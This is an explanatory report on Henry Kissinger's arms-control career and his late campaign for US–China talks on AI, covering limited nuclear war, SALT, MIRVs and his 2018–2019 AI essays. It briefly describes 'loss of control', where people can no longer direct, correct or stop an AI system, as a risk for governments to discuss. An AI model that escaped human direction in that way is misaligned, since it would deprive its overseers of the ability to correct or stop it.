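# Kissinger's last campaign: arms control between the United States and China on artificial intelligence

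## Who Kissinger was and what arms control means

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was an American strategist and diplomat who shaped United States foreign policy under Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford and last held cabinet office in 1977. In 2023 he urged the United States and China to agree on limits to the most dangerous uses of artificial intelligence (AI), much as the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on limits to nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing that July, and in October he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published the proposal in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. He died on 29 November.

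### From Harvard to Beijing

Kissinger's family were German Jews who emigrated to New York in 1938. He served in the US Army during the Second World War, earned a doctorate at Harvard in 1954 and stayed to teach, becoming known for his books on nuclear strategy. In the 1950s and 1960s he advised several government bodies, including the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to the Office of the Historian's *Biographies of the Secretaries of State*. Nixon appointed him national security adviser, the president's chief aide on foreign and military affairs, in January 1969, and secretary of state in September 1973. He was the first person to serve in both posts, and he held them at the same time for two years. His policy of détente, or easing tension with the Soviet Union, led to arms control agreements, as Benac wrote in *Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Nixon and Ford, dies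 at 100* (2023).

Kissinger's standing in China goes back to July 1971, when the United States still recognised the government in Taiwan as the government of all China and had no diplomatic relations with Beijing. On a visit to Pakistan he feigned illness and flew secretly to Beijing, where he held talks with Premier Zhou Enlai from 9 to 11 July that cleared the way for Nixon's own visit in February 1972. The documents in Dube's *Getting to Beijing* (2011) record more than two years of preparation. Nixon told Kissinger as early as 1 February 1969 to encourage the idea that the administration was exploring a rapprochement, and messages then went through Warsaw, Paris, Romania and Pakistan. Beijing had its own reasons for seeking contact. Burr (2002), drawing on the work of the historian Chen Jian, recounts that two Chinese marshals whom Mao Zedong had asked for advice in 1969 proposed using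 the United States as leverage against Moscow. Kissinger's most famous success therefore came when both governments already wanted contact and when, unlike in 2023, a president had sent him.

Chinese officials and scholars admired him for putting ideology aside at the height of the Cold War. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2023), the Chinese government counted more than 100 visits by him to China, and he had met every top leader of communist China from Mao to Xi. He kept going when others stayed away after the army's crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests, and met the Communist Party leader Jiang Zemin three times between 1989 and 1991.

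The same report contains an early example of the influence attributed to him. The Chinese scholar Wang Jisi wrote in 2023 that Kissinger had helped to free Harry Wu, a Chinese American rights advocate whom Beijing detained in 1995, by arguing that one man was not worth a quarrel between the two countries. China deported Wu soon afterwards. But the US government was also pressing for his release, so Wang's recollection alone does not show how much Kissinger's advice contributed.

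In *Why Kissinger Went to China—Again* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Drezner read Beijing's warm welcome of Kissinger in July 2023 as a signal that China would respond better to the friendlier American policies of an earlier period. Dennis Wilder, a former US government analyst of China, told The San Juan Daily Star that the welcome looked like a strategy to court people who might change opinions in Washington.

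### Critics and clients

Many people outside China regarded Kissinger as a war criminal. The case against him in The Intercept's *Henry Kissinger, Top U.S. Diplomat Responsible for Millions of Deaths* (2023) includes US attacks in Cambodia that killed as many as 150,000 civilians, his support for Pakistan's military ruler during the 1971 slaughter in what is now Bangladesh, and his and Ford's approval of Indonesia's invasion of East Timor, in which about 200,000 people died. He also worked to bring down Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, and encouraged the Argentine junta in its campaign of torture and murder. His biographer Greg Grandin put the death toll at three million or more.

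That total depends on how much blame one assigns to Kissinger for killings by other governments. His own part in the decisions is easier to establish, because much of the paperwork survives. On the day he died, the National Security Archive published *Henry Kissinger* (2023), a selection of declassified memoranda and telephone transcripts on Chile, the secret bombing and the wiretapping of his own aides. Kissinger never accepted the charge. Shortly before his hundredth birthday, he told a television interviewer that talk of criminality was "a reflection of their ignorance" and that the bombing of Cambodia had been a necessary step.

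Other criticism concerns money. In 1982 Kissinger founded Kissinger Associates, a consulting firm that advised large companies on their dealings with governments. The New Statesman (2023) described him from then on as a business figure rather than a diplomatic one, with clients that included American Express, Fiat and Rio Tinto, as well as others in Russia, China and the Gulf. In 2002 he gave up the chairmanship of the official inquiry into the September 11 attacks rather than hand over a list of his clients. Drezner argued that the firm sold access to leaders, in Beijing as much as in Washington, and that every audience with Xi helped maintain that access. This is a good explanation of why Kissinger would fly to Beijing at 100, but it explains less well why he spent his last years on AI, a subject in which he had no reputation to profit from.

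### Deterrence, arms control, verification and nonproliferation

Kissinger took his ideas about AI from the theory of nuclear weapons, and four of its terms recur throughout the story.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening harm that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept nuclear missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not reliably find and destroy in a first strike, so an attacker had to expect retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of deterrence theory, compared such a standoff to an exchange of hostages. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), he concluded from the comparison that weapons that can devastate cities but cannot hit the other side's missiles make war less likely, because they give neither government a reason to strike first. Accurate missiles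 aimed at other missiles make war more likely, because their owner may hope to win by firing early, and the enemy may fire early for fear of losing its own missiles on the ground.

Arms control consists of agreed or tacit limits that rivals place on weapons or their use, to make war less likely or less destructive. The most widely used definition comes from a 1961 book by Schelling and Morton Halperin. Krepon quotes it in *Defining Arms Control* (2009), along with several rival definitions from the same years. Schelling and Halperin started from the premise that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Kissinger's version from the same period was narrower. He wanted each side to have retaliatory forces that the other could not destroy, and he thought the task was "to maintain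 an equilibrium between them", not to abolish them.

This separates arms control from disarmament, whose supporters regard the weapons themselves as the cause of war and want to get rid of them. An arms control agreement can even allow more weapons of a given type if the increase makes a surprise attack less tempting. Arms control also does not require a treaty. Larsen, in *An Introduction to Arms Control* (2002), includes informal, unilateral and verbal undertakings, and gives the American and Soviet presidential initiatives of 1991–1992 as the best-known case. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced, without a negotiated text, that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons.

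Schelling and his colleagues held that nuclear war would be so ruinous for both sides that governments could negotiate about it while remaining opponents in everything else. Before the late 1950s, most people had assumed that rivals had to settle their political quarrels before they could limit their arms. Any proposal for US–China arms control on AI has to start from Schelling's premise, because the two countries show no sign of settling their differences over Taiwan or trade. Larsen also gives the case against arms control, which is that it makes a country's safety depend partly on the good behaviour of a likely enemy and can mean holding fewer weapons than a cautious planner would choose.

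Verification, the means by which each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement, is supposed to reduce that risk. Early US–Soviet talks stalled over it. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, the United States, an open society with fewer secrets to protect, usually wanted inspection before disarmament, while the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first and inspection later, if at all. For more than a decade after 1945, the negotiators produced nothing tangible. Satellites later let each side count the other's missile silos. Moscow did not agree to let American inspectors into its missile bases until the 1987 treaty that abolished both countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

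Nonproliferation is the effort to stop a weapon or technology from spreading to more states or groups. The United States and the Soviet Union found this easier than limiting their own weapons. In 1968, while both were still enlarging their arsenals, they jointly sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear plants. Two rivals can therefore cooperate against a danger from third parties well before they trust each other.

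### Official talks, Track II and readouts

In official talks, diplomats or leaders speak for their governments and can commit them. Track II talks are unofficial talks between private experts from rival countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. The classic example is the Pugwash conferences, which brought American and Soviet scientists together from 1957. Participants cannot promise anything on their governments' behalf, but they can try out ideas that an official could not raise without seeming to make an offer, and they can report at home what they heard.

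Kissinger's trip of July 2023 does not fit neatly under either heading. The State Department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, said that Kissinger had gone "under his own volition" and was not acting for the US government. But Miller also said, according to Taiwan News, that Chinese officials had told Secretary of State Antony Blinken of the visit a month ahead, and that Kissinger might brief American officials on his return, as he had done before. A private citizen who meets a head of state and then talks to his own government can carry messages, but it would take separate evidence to show that Kissinger carried any or that anyone acted on them.

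Much of the public evidence about such meetings comes from readouts, the summaries that governments publish afterwards. Each government chooses what to include in its own readout and seldom releases a transcript to check it against. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023) that Xi called Kissinger an old friend and that Kissinger stressed the importance of the one-China principle. The ministry did not mention AI. Caixin Global (2023) listed AI, Taiwan and Ukraine among the subjects Kissinger had discussed the day before with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. Xi and Kissinger may also have discussed AI and the ministry left it out, or the subject may never have come up. The readout is much better evidence of what the Chinese government wanted the public to know than of whether the two men discussed AI.

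Participants' own accounts, including Kissinger's, have similar weaknesses. In his 1979 memoirs, Kissinger wrote that he and Zhou had mentioned Taiwan "only briefly" in their first session in 1971. When the American record was released in 2001, more than twenty years after the memoirs, Burr found discussion of Taiwan on about nine of its 46 pages, including a commitment by Kissinger to withdraw two-thirds of the US troops on the island once the Vietnam War had ended. Burr suspects that Kissinger played down the subject to avoid provoking American conservatives or the government in Taipei. Historians had to correct his account from American papers alone because the Chinese archives remained largely closed.

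### Frontier models and the dangers states might discuss

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can answer questions, write software, analyse images and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI programs each did one job. Building a frontier model takes very large amounts of data and compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply, so only a few companies can do it, most of them American or Chinese. A frontier model from 2023 is ordinary a few years later because newer models are more capable.

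One of several dangers for governments to discuss is misuse by small groups, such as terrorists who use a model to help make a biological weapon or criminals who use one to break into a power grid. The nearest nuclear precedent for this danger is nonproliferation, because the United States and China are both possible victims and neither gains if such abilities spread.

Using AI in military decisions sets the two governments against each other more directly. Commanders may come to rely on software that selects targets or recommends responses faster than anyone can check them. The gravest case is nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and equipment through which a state orders or prevents the use of nuclear weapons. A false alarm there could start a war nobody intended, the kind of accident the arms control theorists of 1960 had in mind.

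Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It has no close counterpart in the history of nuclear weapons, since a warhead does nothing until someone launches it. Neither the United States nor China would benefit from losing control, but each may fear that if it slows down for safety, the other will take the lead.

### The campaign and the question of influence

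This report refers often to two of Kissinger's collaborators, Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt. Allison, the first dean of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and a former assistant secretary of defense, became Kissinger's student in 1965. He recalled in *How Henry Kissinger Shaped My Life* (2023) that they were still meeting every few weeks at the end of Kissinger's life. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and wrote a book on AI with Kissinger in 2021. Both men were Kissinger's friends, so their accounts of his influence may be biased.

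In November 2023, four months after Kissinger's visit to Beijing and two weeks before his death, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to open official talks on AI. Officials held the first session in Geneva the following May. The timing is equally consistent with Kissinger's campaign as a private citizen having had a large influence or none. The two governments had their own reasons to talk, and Drezner had predicted in July that Kissinger's meeting with Xi would make no difference to US-China relations.

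## 1955–1974: Kissinger on limited nuclear war and arms control

Kissinger came to nuclear strategy almost by accident. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he recalled that he and a Harvard colleague had argued about it "in the way amateurs do", and that the colleague sent his notes to *Foreign Affairs*, which printed them. This led the Council on Foreign Relations, the New York association that publishes the journal, to make him director of a study group on nuclear weapons in 1955. Gordon Dean, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired the group. Its members included McGeorge Bundy of Harvard, General James Gavin and Paul Nitze, a former head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, according to Krepon's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (2010) on Arms Control Wonk. Kissinger drew on their discussions for his own *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*,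 published in the summer of 1957, when he was 34. The book made him famous. History News Network's *Henry Kissinger in the 1950s backed the use of tactical nukes* describes a front-page newspaper story that summer on whether a "little" nuclear war was as outlandish as it sounded.

The book attacked official policy. On 12 January 1954, at a Council lunch, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had announced that the United States would answer communist aggression at a time and place of its own choosing, with any weapon it had. Journalists soon called this "massive retaliation". The Eisenhower administration liked it partly because bombers cost less than large armies. Nitze was in the audience and was appalled, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. He pointed out that the United States had held a near monopoly of deliverable atomic bombs in 1950, and that this had not stopped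 Stalin from approving the North Korean invasion of the South.

### Why Kissinger thought nobody would believe the threat

*Extracts from "Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy"*, a page-by-page summary by an unnamed reader, sets out Kissinger's argument most clearly. By the mid-1950s the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and was building the aircraft to deliver them. Once it could devastate American cities, Kissinger argued, an all-out war would ruin both countries, whichever had more bombs. An American president would therefore start one only if the nation's survival were plainly at stake, and Soviet leaders could work that out. They could take what they wanted in small steps, none of which looked worth a world war, and each time Washington would have to choose between a ruinous war and another retreat.

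Kissinger's main evidence was the Korean War, which the United States had fought for three years without using the nuclear weapons its military planning was built around. He added that in every crisis from Korea to Suez, countries without nuclear weapons had behaved as if no other country had them either.

Kissinger and Nitze agreed up to this point. In a 1954 memorandum, Nitze had compared massive retaliation to a town that thinks it cannot afford policemen and relies on being able to burn the whole place down. But Nitze concluded that the United States needed more conventional forces. He wrote of victory or a just peace that "we must attain it with non-atomic means while deterring an atomic war". Kissinger instead proposed using nuclear weapons in smaller wars. He and others called this limited nuclear war, in which both sides use nuclear weapons but restrict targets, area or explosive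 power.

He thought such a war possible because he defined limited war by its purpose. "Limited war is essentially a political act," he wrote, in a line quoted in *Political and humanitarian approaches to limitation of warfare*. A government fighting such a war wants to change its opponent's mind about a particular dispute and does not need to destroy that opponent. The loser will then prefer a local defeat to national destruction. Both governments want to keep the fighting from spreading, so each has a reason to respect limits that the other respects. He insisted that this would work only if the United States also kept a well-protected force for all-out retaliation, because fear of a larger war kept the smaller one limited.

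Kissinger argued that the winning side in a limited war has to be the more careful one, because the more it gains, the more tempted the loser will be to threaten all-out war. A strategy of limited war could therefore never deliver a large victory, and he warned against treating it as an easy way to impose unconditional surrender.

His reasons for wanting the smaller wars to be nuclear were more speculative, because nobody had ever fought a battle of the kind he described. He argued that nuclear firepower would let small, mobile units supplied by air replace massed armies, which would offset the Soviet advantage in manpower. These units would not need large airfields or supply centres, so neither side would gain much by bombing cities. He also thought Americans would be better at this kind of fighting, because scattered units need officers who act on their own initiative, and the Soviet system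 trained people to follow a plan. This last claim rested on a belief about national character.

### The restraints he proposed

Kissinger wanted the United States to announce in advance what it understood by limited war. In the book he suggested that it promise not to use weapons of more than 500 kilotons unless the enemy did so first, and not to attack the enemy's strategic bomber bases or cities more than about 500 miles behind the battle zone. Cities inside the zone could escape attack by declaring themselves open, meaning free of military forces, and inspectors would stay there during the fighting to confirm that they were. Diplomats would keep talking throughout the war to explain each side's limits and offer terms.

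These ceilings were very high. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, so Kissinger's limit allowed weapons about 33 times as powerful. The area destroyed by blast grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so each such weapon could flatten about ten times the area destroyed at Hiroshima. In Central Europe, most of the cities on both sides would have been within 500 miles of the front.

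The restraints were also his first arms control scheme, an unusual one because it limited how governments would use weapons rather than how many they had. He thought reductions might make matters worse, since a country with few bombs would save them for the most destructive purposes. He also doubted that inspection would protect against surprise attack. Inspection had made sense when armies took weeks to mobilise, but bombers already on their runways could leave within hours, and the schemes then under discussion would add little to the warning existing methods gave. He thought negotiators should try to make war less horrible if it came. Krepon quotes a passage in which Kissinger hoped that disarmament talks might win some Soviet acceptance of such rules, once the generals had worked them out.

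### Would the limits hold?

Most of the critics accepted Kissinger's case against massive retaliation but doubted his remedy, limited nuclear war. NATO had already simulated a nuclear defence of West Germany in the exercise Carte Blanche in June 1955. Umpires counted more than 300 simulated bombs and estimated that 1.7 million Germans would die in a few days. Kissinger knew the exercise well and took it as proof that the alliance needed a better doctrine, but his opponents thought it proved that no country would want to be defended this way.

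William Kaufmann, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, reviewed the book in *World Politics* in 1958. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk reprinted, he complained that nowhere does Kissinger "take stock of domestic and foreign attitudes" towards nuclear weapons. Kaufmann argued that public alarm over fallout and testing was a political force, and that Kissinger wrote as if a firm stand would dispel it. This disturbed him most in the pages on limited nuclear war, which depended on allies agreeing to fight that way. Nitze had sat in the study group but wrote a hostile review in *The Reporter*. In it, he pointed out an error in Kissinger's account of how a bomb's effects grow with its power, which Kissinger corrected after the first printing.

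Hans Morgenthau, the leading academic theorist of power politics, was friendlier. Gyamba (2026), in *How Henry A. Kissinger's Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy Moved Away*, recounts that Morgenthau praised Kissinger for joining military to political thinking but doubted that either of two conditions for a limited atomic war would be met. The war would have to be fought in large, thinly populated spaces, because in a crowded country nobody could tell an attack on troops from an attack on the population. Political and military leaders on both sides would also need unfailing judgement and self-restraint.

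Thomas Schelling explained why the limits themselves were likely to fail. Enemies at war can seldom negotiate rules, so each has to guess which limit the other will recognise, and a limit works only if it stands out from the alternatives. In the Second World War, the main belligerents in Europe kept to "no gas" on the battlefield. They could hardly have arrived at a rule allowing gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, without negotiating. Nuclear weapons presented the same choice, Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a passage that appears in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. "No nuclears" is simple, but once a few are allowed, there is no obvious reason to stop at ten rather than eleven, or at airfields rather than bridges.

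This is a stronger objection than the common one that war always escalates, because it applies even if both governments want to stop. Nothing distinguished Kissinger's figure of 500 kilotons from 400 or 600, and a commander under attack could not have measured the difference. Ruhl (2020), in *It's better to forget physics*, found that advocates of limited nuclear war openly described the category of "tactical" nuclear weapons as arbitrary and illogical, but defended it as necessary. There was little sign that Moscow would accept such limits. When a British pamphlet made a similar case, a Soviet foreign affairs monthly compared its supporters to a murderer who assures his victim that he will use the pretty little Browning and leave the heavy Mauser at home.

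The physicist Edward Teller, a principal designer of the hydrogen bomb, took the opposite view. In *The Feasibility of Arms Control* (1960), he wrote that a limited nuclear war "can very well stay limited" if the two sides restricted their aims and the area of fighting and did not worry about the size of the explosions. He thought the danger of an all-out attack would be lowest during such a war, because American forces would be on full alert. Teller was right that wars had usually been limited by aim and area. But a false warning is most dangerous when both sides are on full alert, and he did not consider how Soviet commanders would interpret American bombers ready to take off.

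### What he withdrew in 1960 and 1961

Kissinger changed his mind within three years. His essay "Limited War: Conventional or Nuclear?", published in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, is more careful than the book. In it, he recalls that he once advocated a nuclear strategy and says that several developments shifted his view.

Its most damaging passage is about the American armed forces, which still had no agreed idea of what a limited nuclear war was fifteen years into the nuclear age. The Air Force thought it meant controlling a defined air space, the Army destroying whatever could affect the ground battle, including communications centres, and the Navy eliminating ports. The services usually settled disputes about targets "by addition", letting each destroy what it considered essential. A war fought this way might be impossible to tell from an all-out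 one, and Soviet commanders had no chance of inferring limits that the Pentagon could not define.

The weapons had changed too. In the mid-1950s nuclear material was scarce, and Kissinger had assumed that the Soviet Union could not equip both its bombers and its armies with nuclear weapons, but by 1960 it could. Both armies would then suffer terrible losses, and the side with more replacements would have the advantage, so nuclear weapons no longer made up for smaller numbers. Air superiority now also required destroying the enemy's medium-range missiles, many of them far behind the front, which would widen the war. If those missiles were spared, the result would probably be a stalemate, with the disputed country in ruins. Kissinger observed that if a Soviet attack devastated West Germany, Moscow would gain even if it withdrew to its starting point, because every other threatened country would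 see what happened to those that resisted.

He also accepted much of Schelling's argument. He agreed that the line between conventional and nuclear weapons was "more familiar and therefore easier to maintain" than any line among nuclear weapons. Arms control talks were reinforcing it, he thought, because negotiators treated all nuclear weapons as uniquely horrifying. He concluded that the United States should build up its conventional forces until nuclear weapons were its last resort rather than its only one. He wanted separate nuclear and conventional commands, so that a hard-pressed colonel could not decide to use nuclear weapons.

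Kissinger no longer recommended relying on nuclear weapons from the outset, but he still defended limited nuclear war as an option. He argued that conventional forces were useless against an enemy who could threaten nuclear attack and expect surrender, and that limited nuclear war was still preferable to all-out war. He refused to promise that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first. He also rejected the claim that governments would accept a conventional defeat but never a nuclear one, because he thought a government decides whether to widen a war by the value of what is at stake. He suggested that a limited nuclear war lasting one day might carry less risk of escalation than a conventional war lasting a year.

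The essay's closing remark on inspection is more useful than anything on the subject in the book. Kissinger wrote that the demands on inspection become excessive when a country's position is so precarious that even a minor violation could overturn it. For example, if each side may keep 20 missiles, a side that hides ten more increases its force by half, so inspectors must find every one. If each may keep 1,000, ten hidden missiles add only one per cent and hardly matter. Strong, well-protected forces on both sides therefore make verification easier, and very deep cuts make it harder. "Arms Control, Inspection and Surprise Attack", which he published in *Foreign Affairs* the same year, also discusses the connection between inspection and the vulnerability of forces.

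He expanded the new position into a general programme in *The Necessity for Choice* (January 1961). The Harvard Crimson quoted the book's central idea, that deterrence would be complete if an aggressor could not win whatever form his attack took. This required strong forces for limited war and a retaliatory force that no first strike could destroy. If deterrence failed, limited war would at least give governments time to settle before retaliation became automatic. The Spectator (1961) pointed out that the West would have to maintain three armouries, one strategic nuclear, one tactical nuclear and one conventional.

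Kissinger also made a serious error in the book by treating the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles, as settled fact. Within months, American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles and that the United States was ahead. Many well-informed people made the same mistake, but few based policy on the gap so confidently.

### Limited options in the White House

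Graham Allison writes in his memoir of their friendship that Kissinger rejected limited nuclear war as he came to see the risk of escalation, and that by 1969 he had concluded that no duty was higher than preventing nuclear war. Gyamba also thinks Kissinger moved away from the doctrine once he held power. The declassified papers complicate this account.

Early in 1969 the Pentagon briefed Nixon on the plans he had inherited, and the president was "appalled", by one aide's account in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War*. All the options were enormous. By late 1971 a pre-emptive attack on Soviet bloc forces and war industry would have used some 4,200 nuclear weapons against 6,500 installations. Soon after the briefing Kissinger asked the Pentagon to study smaller options. The military was slow to respond, and he was still pressing the case to Nixon years later,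 in a memorandum published with other records of 1973–1976. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *"Too Mild a Nuclear Option"?*, he wrote that the idea of winning through virtually unlimited nuclear exchanges had become "increasingly irrational", because the Soviet Union could destroy the United States even if the United States struck first. He argued, much as he had in 1957 when the arsenals were smaller, that a threat nobody believed weakened deterrence.

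In January 1974 Nixon signed a directive ordering plans for limited nuclear options, intended to end a war early on acceptable terms. Kissinger's views in office were therefore closer to those of 1957 than Allison's account suggests. A president who can only kill tens of millions of people or do nothing is in an intolerable position, which was a reason to want smaller options. But wanting a smaller option does not make escalation controllable, and the directive left unanswered Schelling's question about where the two sides would stop. Kissinger's biographer Niall Ferguson observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that NATO's planners had meanwhile absorbed much of what academic theorists rejected.

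### The agreements of 1972

Kissinger's main achievement in arms control came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, which opened in November 1969. An official American delegation under Gerard Smith met the Soviet side in Helsinki and Vienna, while Kissinger bargained privately with the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, often without telling Smith. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

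The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences because they could undermine deterrence. By 1972 each country could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. A government with good defences might hope to escape this condition by destroying most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and shooting down the few that were launched. Its rival would then build more missiles to overwhelm the defences, and in a crisis might fire them early. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. A hundred interceptors could do little against thousands of warheads. The treaty had no end date and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

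The other agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. On land, the United States kept 1,054 and the Soviet Union about 1,600. At sea, the limits were 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted lower totals because the agreement did not cover bombers, of which it had many more, and because its missiles carried more warheads. Each side checked the other by satellite, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. Satellites could do this because silos are large and do not move. Kissinger's doubts in 1957 were about inspection as a safeguard against surprise attack, which was harder than counting launchers whose number changed slowly.

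Rules of conduct achieved less. In June 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev signed an Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, promising restraint and consultation in dangerous situations. Kissinger had been one of its main architects through more than a year of negotiation, but he later dismissed it as having achieved little of value.

### The missiles that SALT did not count

SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. American engineers had already developed the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which allowed one missile to send several warheads to different targets. The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968 and began to deploy them in June 1970, during the talks, on a missile with three warheads.

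To see the effect on stability, suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, it takes two warheads to destroy a silo, and no warhead misses.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Silos destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Defender's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 67 | 100 | 33 | 0 |

With one warhead on each missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys half the enemy's force and has nothing left, while the victim still has 50 missiles. With three on each, the attacker can destroy all 100 enemy missiles by firing 67, which carry the 200 warheads needed, and keep 33 in reserve with 99 warheads. In general, dividing the warheads on each missile by the number needed per silo gives the silos destroyed per missile fired. Striking first becomes advantageous when this ratio exceeds one. Both sides have 100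 launchers in every row of the table, so adding warheads to each missile would not violate a freeze on launchers.

Real attackers would have done worse, because missiles fail and warheads miss. Neither country kept all its weapons in silos, either. American submarines at sea would have survived a perfect attack on every silo and could have destroyed the Soviet Union by themselves. MIRVs were dangerous mainly in a crisis, when they gave both sides the motive for firing early that Schelling had described in 1960.

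In April 1970 the American negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with inspection on Soviet territory, which Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet side proposed a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing, which would have let its engineers catch up. Satellites could not have verified the Soviet ban, since they cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. But each country could watch the other's tests from a distance, so a test ban agreed early enough might have been verifiable without inspectors. Neither government pursued one seriously. The Pentagon wanted to keep its lead, and it justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty removed most of that justification in 1972, but the United States kept its MIRVs.

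The American lead in MIRVs did not last. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and soon began to fit them to missiles that were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads. American officials then worried for years about the safety of their own silos. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Moscow, which was well behind in the technology, might still have rejected a test ban that froze the American lead.

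### What the record could teach about a new technology

Kissinger would have drawn the lesson that doctrine lags behind invention. "We added the atomic bomb to our arsenal without integrating its implications" into American thinking, he wrote in 1957, as quoted in The Varnished Culture's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*. He explained the lag that April in an article for *Foreign Affairs*, which also appeared in German as *Strategie und Organisation* (1957). Each service asked for every weapon that might help with its own task, the budget office set a ceiling, and officials then adjusted strategy, or even invented it, to fit what the money had bought. He argued that better ideas could matter more than better equipment, citing Germany's victory in 1940 over an Allied army that was larger and at least as well armed. The history of MIRVs supports his view that doctrine lags, and he was among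 those responsible for the lag. Engineers had a working device before anyone in the White House had thought hard about a world in which both sides owned it.

Missile defences may have been easier to limit than MIRVs because few had been deployed, or because governments wanted them less. Missile defences were only beginning to appear in 1972, and the treaty limited them to almost nothing. MIRVs were already in service when Brezhnev and President Ford agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 to a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles a side, more than either then had. But missile defences were also expensive, worked badly and had come within one vote of defeat in the US Senate in 1969, whereas MIRVs were cheap and effective. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that limits are generally easier to agree before a weapon is deployed. The MIRV case supports a narrower lesson about verification, that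 the chance to check a limit can disappear once testing is complete, even if both sides later wish they had taken it.

The same record can be read as a reason to distrust Kissinger's judgement about new weapons. In 1957 he was confident that governments could fight a nuclear war within agreed limits, but three years later he withdrew much of that confidence. Some of his reasons were new, such as the growth of the Soviet stockpile, but another was the disagreement among the American services, which he had already described at length in his article of April 1957. He complained there that each service was seeking its own capacity for all-out war, yet that summer he recommended a strategy that depended on all of them observing the same fine distinctions. After he took office he again asked for limited nuclear options, although in 1960 he had explained why a nuclear war would be hard to limit.

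Kissinger's readiness to revise his views in public counts in his favour, and in 2007 he went further, joining three other former officials in calling for a world without nuclear weapons. He never claimed to have solved the problem he began with. When Allison asked him in 2013 what he would have advised a president who knew that the United States was under nuclear attack, Kissinger said, "I have no answer," and added that no question had tormented him more in government.

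## 2016–July 2023: Kissinger takes up AI and meets Xi Jinping in Beijing

Kissinger came to AI as an outsider, much as he had to nuclear strategy sixty years earlier. According to TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* (2021), Eric Schmidt persuaded him to attend a lecture on AI at the 2016 Bilderberg conference, a private annual meeting of European and North American politicians, executives and academics. Schmidt was then executive chairman of Google, which Kissinger had called a threat to civilisation because he did not want one organisation to control what information people received.

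In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a June 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, Kissinger recalled that he had nearly skipped the session. The speaker described a computer program that had mastered the board game Go by playing against itself and would soon challenge the world's best players. Kissinger wrote that this had happened three years earlier, which would be 2015. That year fits his account better than 2016, when the program, AlphaGo, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March, before the Bilderberg conference met in June. Either way, he had been discussing AI privately for about two years or more before publishing anything on it.

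### From philosophy to strategy, 2018–2019

The 2018 essay had almost nothing to do with weapons. Kissinger compared AI to the printing press and wondered whether humans might share the fate of the Incas, who met a Spanish culture they could not understand. He worried that AI might misread its instructions because it lacked context, that it might change how people think, as AlphaGo had changed a game people had played partly to learn from, and that it might reach correct answers nobody could explain. He asked only for a US presidential commission of "eminent thinkers" to develop a national vision. He did not propose talks with China, and he complained that governments were more likely to study AI's uses for security and intelligence than its effect on the human condition.

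His interest shifted towards security as he spent time with technologists. Schmidt organised seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks. Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist who became dean of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), joined them later, and the three men spent a year of Sunday afternoons writing a book. In August 2019 they published a joint essay, *The Metamorphosis*, in The Atlantic. *The Metamorphosis* dropped Kissinger's 2018 claim that AI "establishes its own objectives" and said instead that AI had no independently developed intent or goals.

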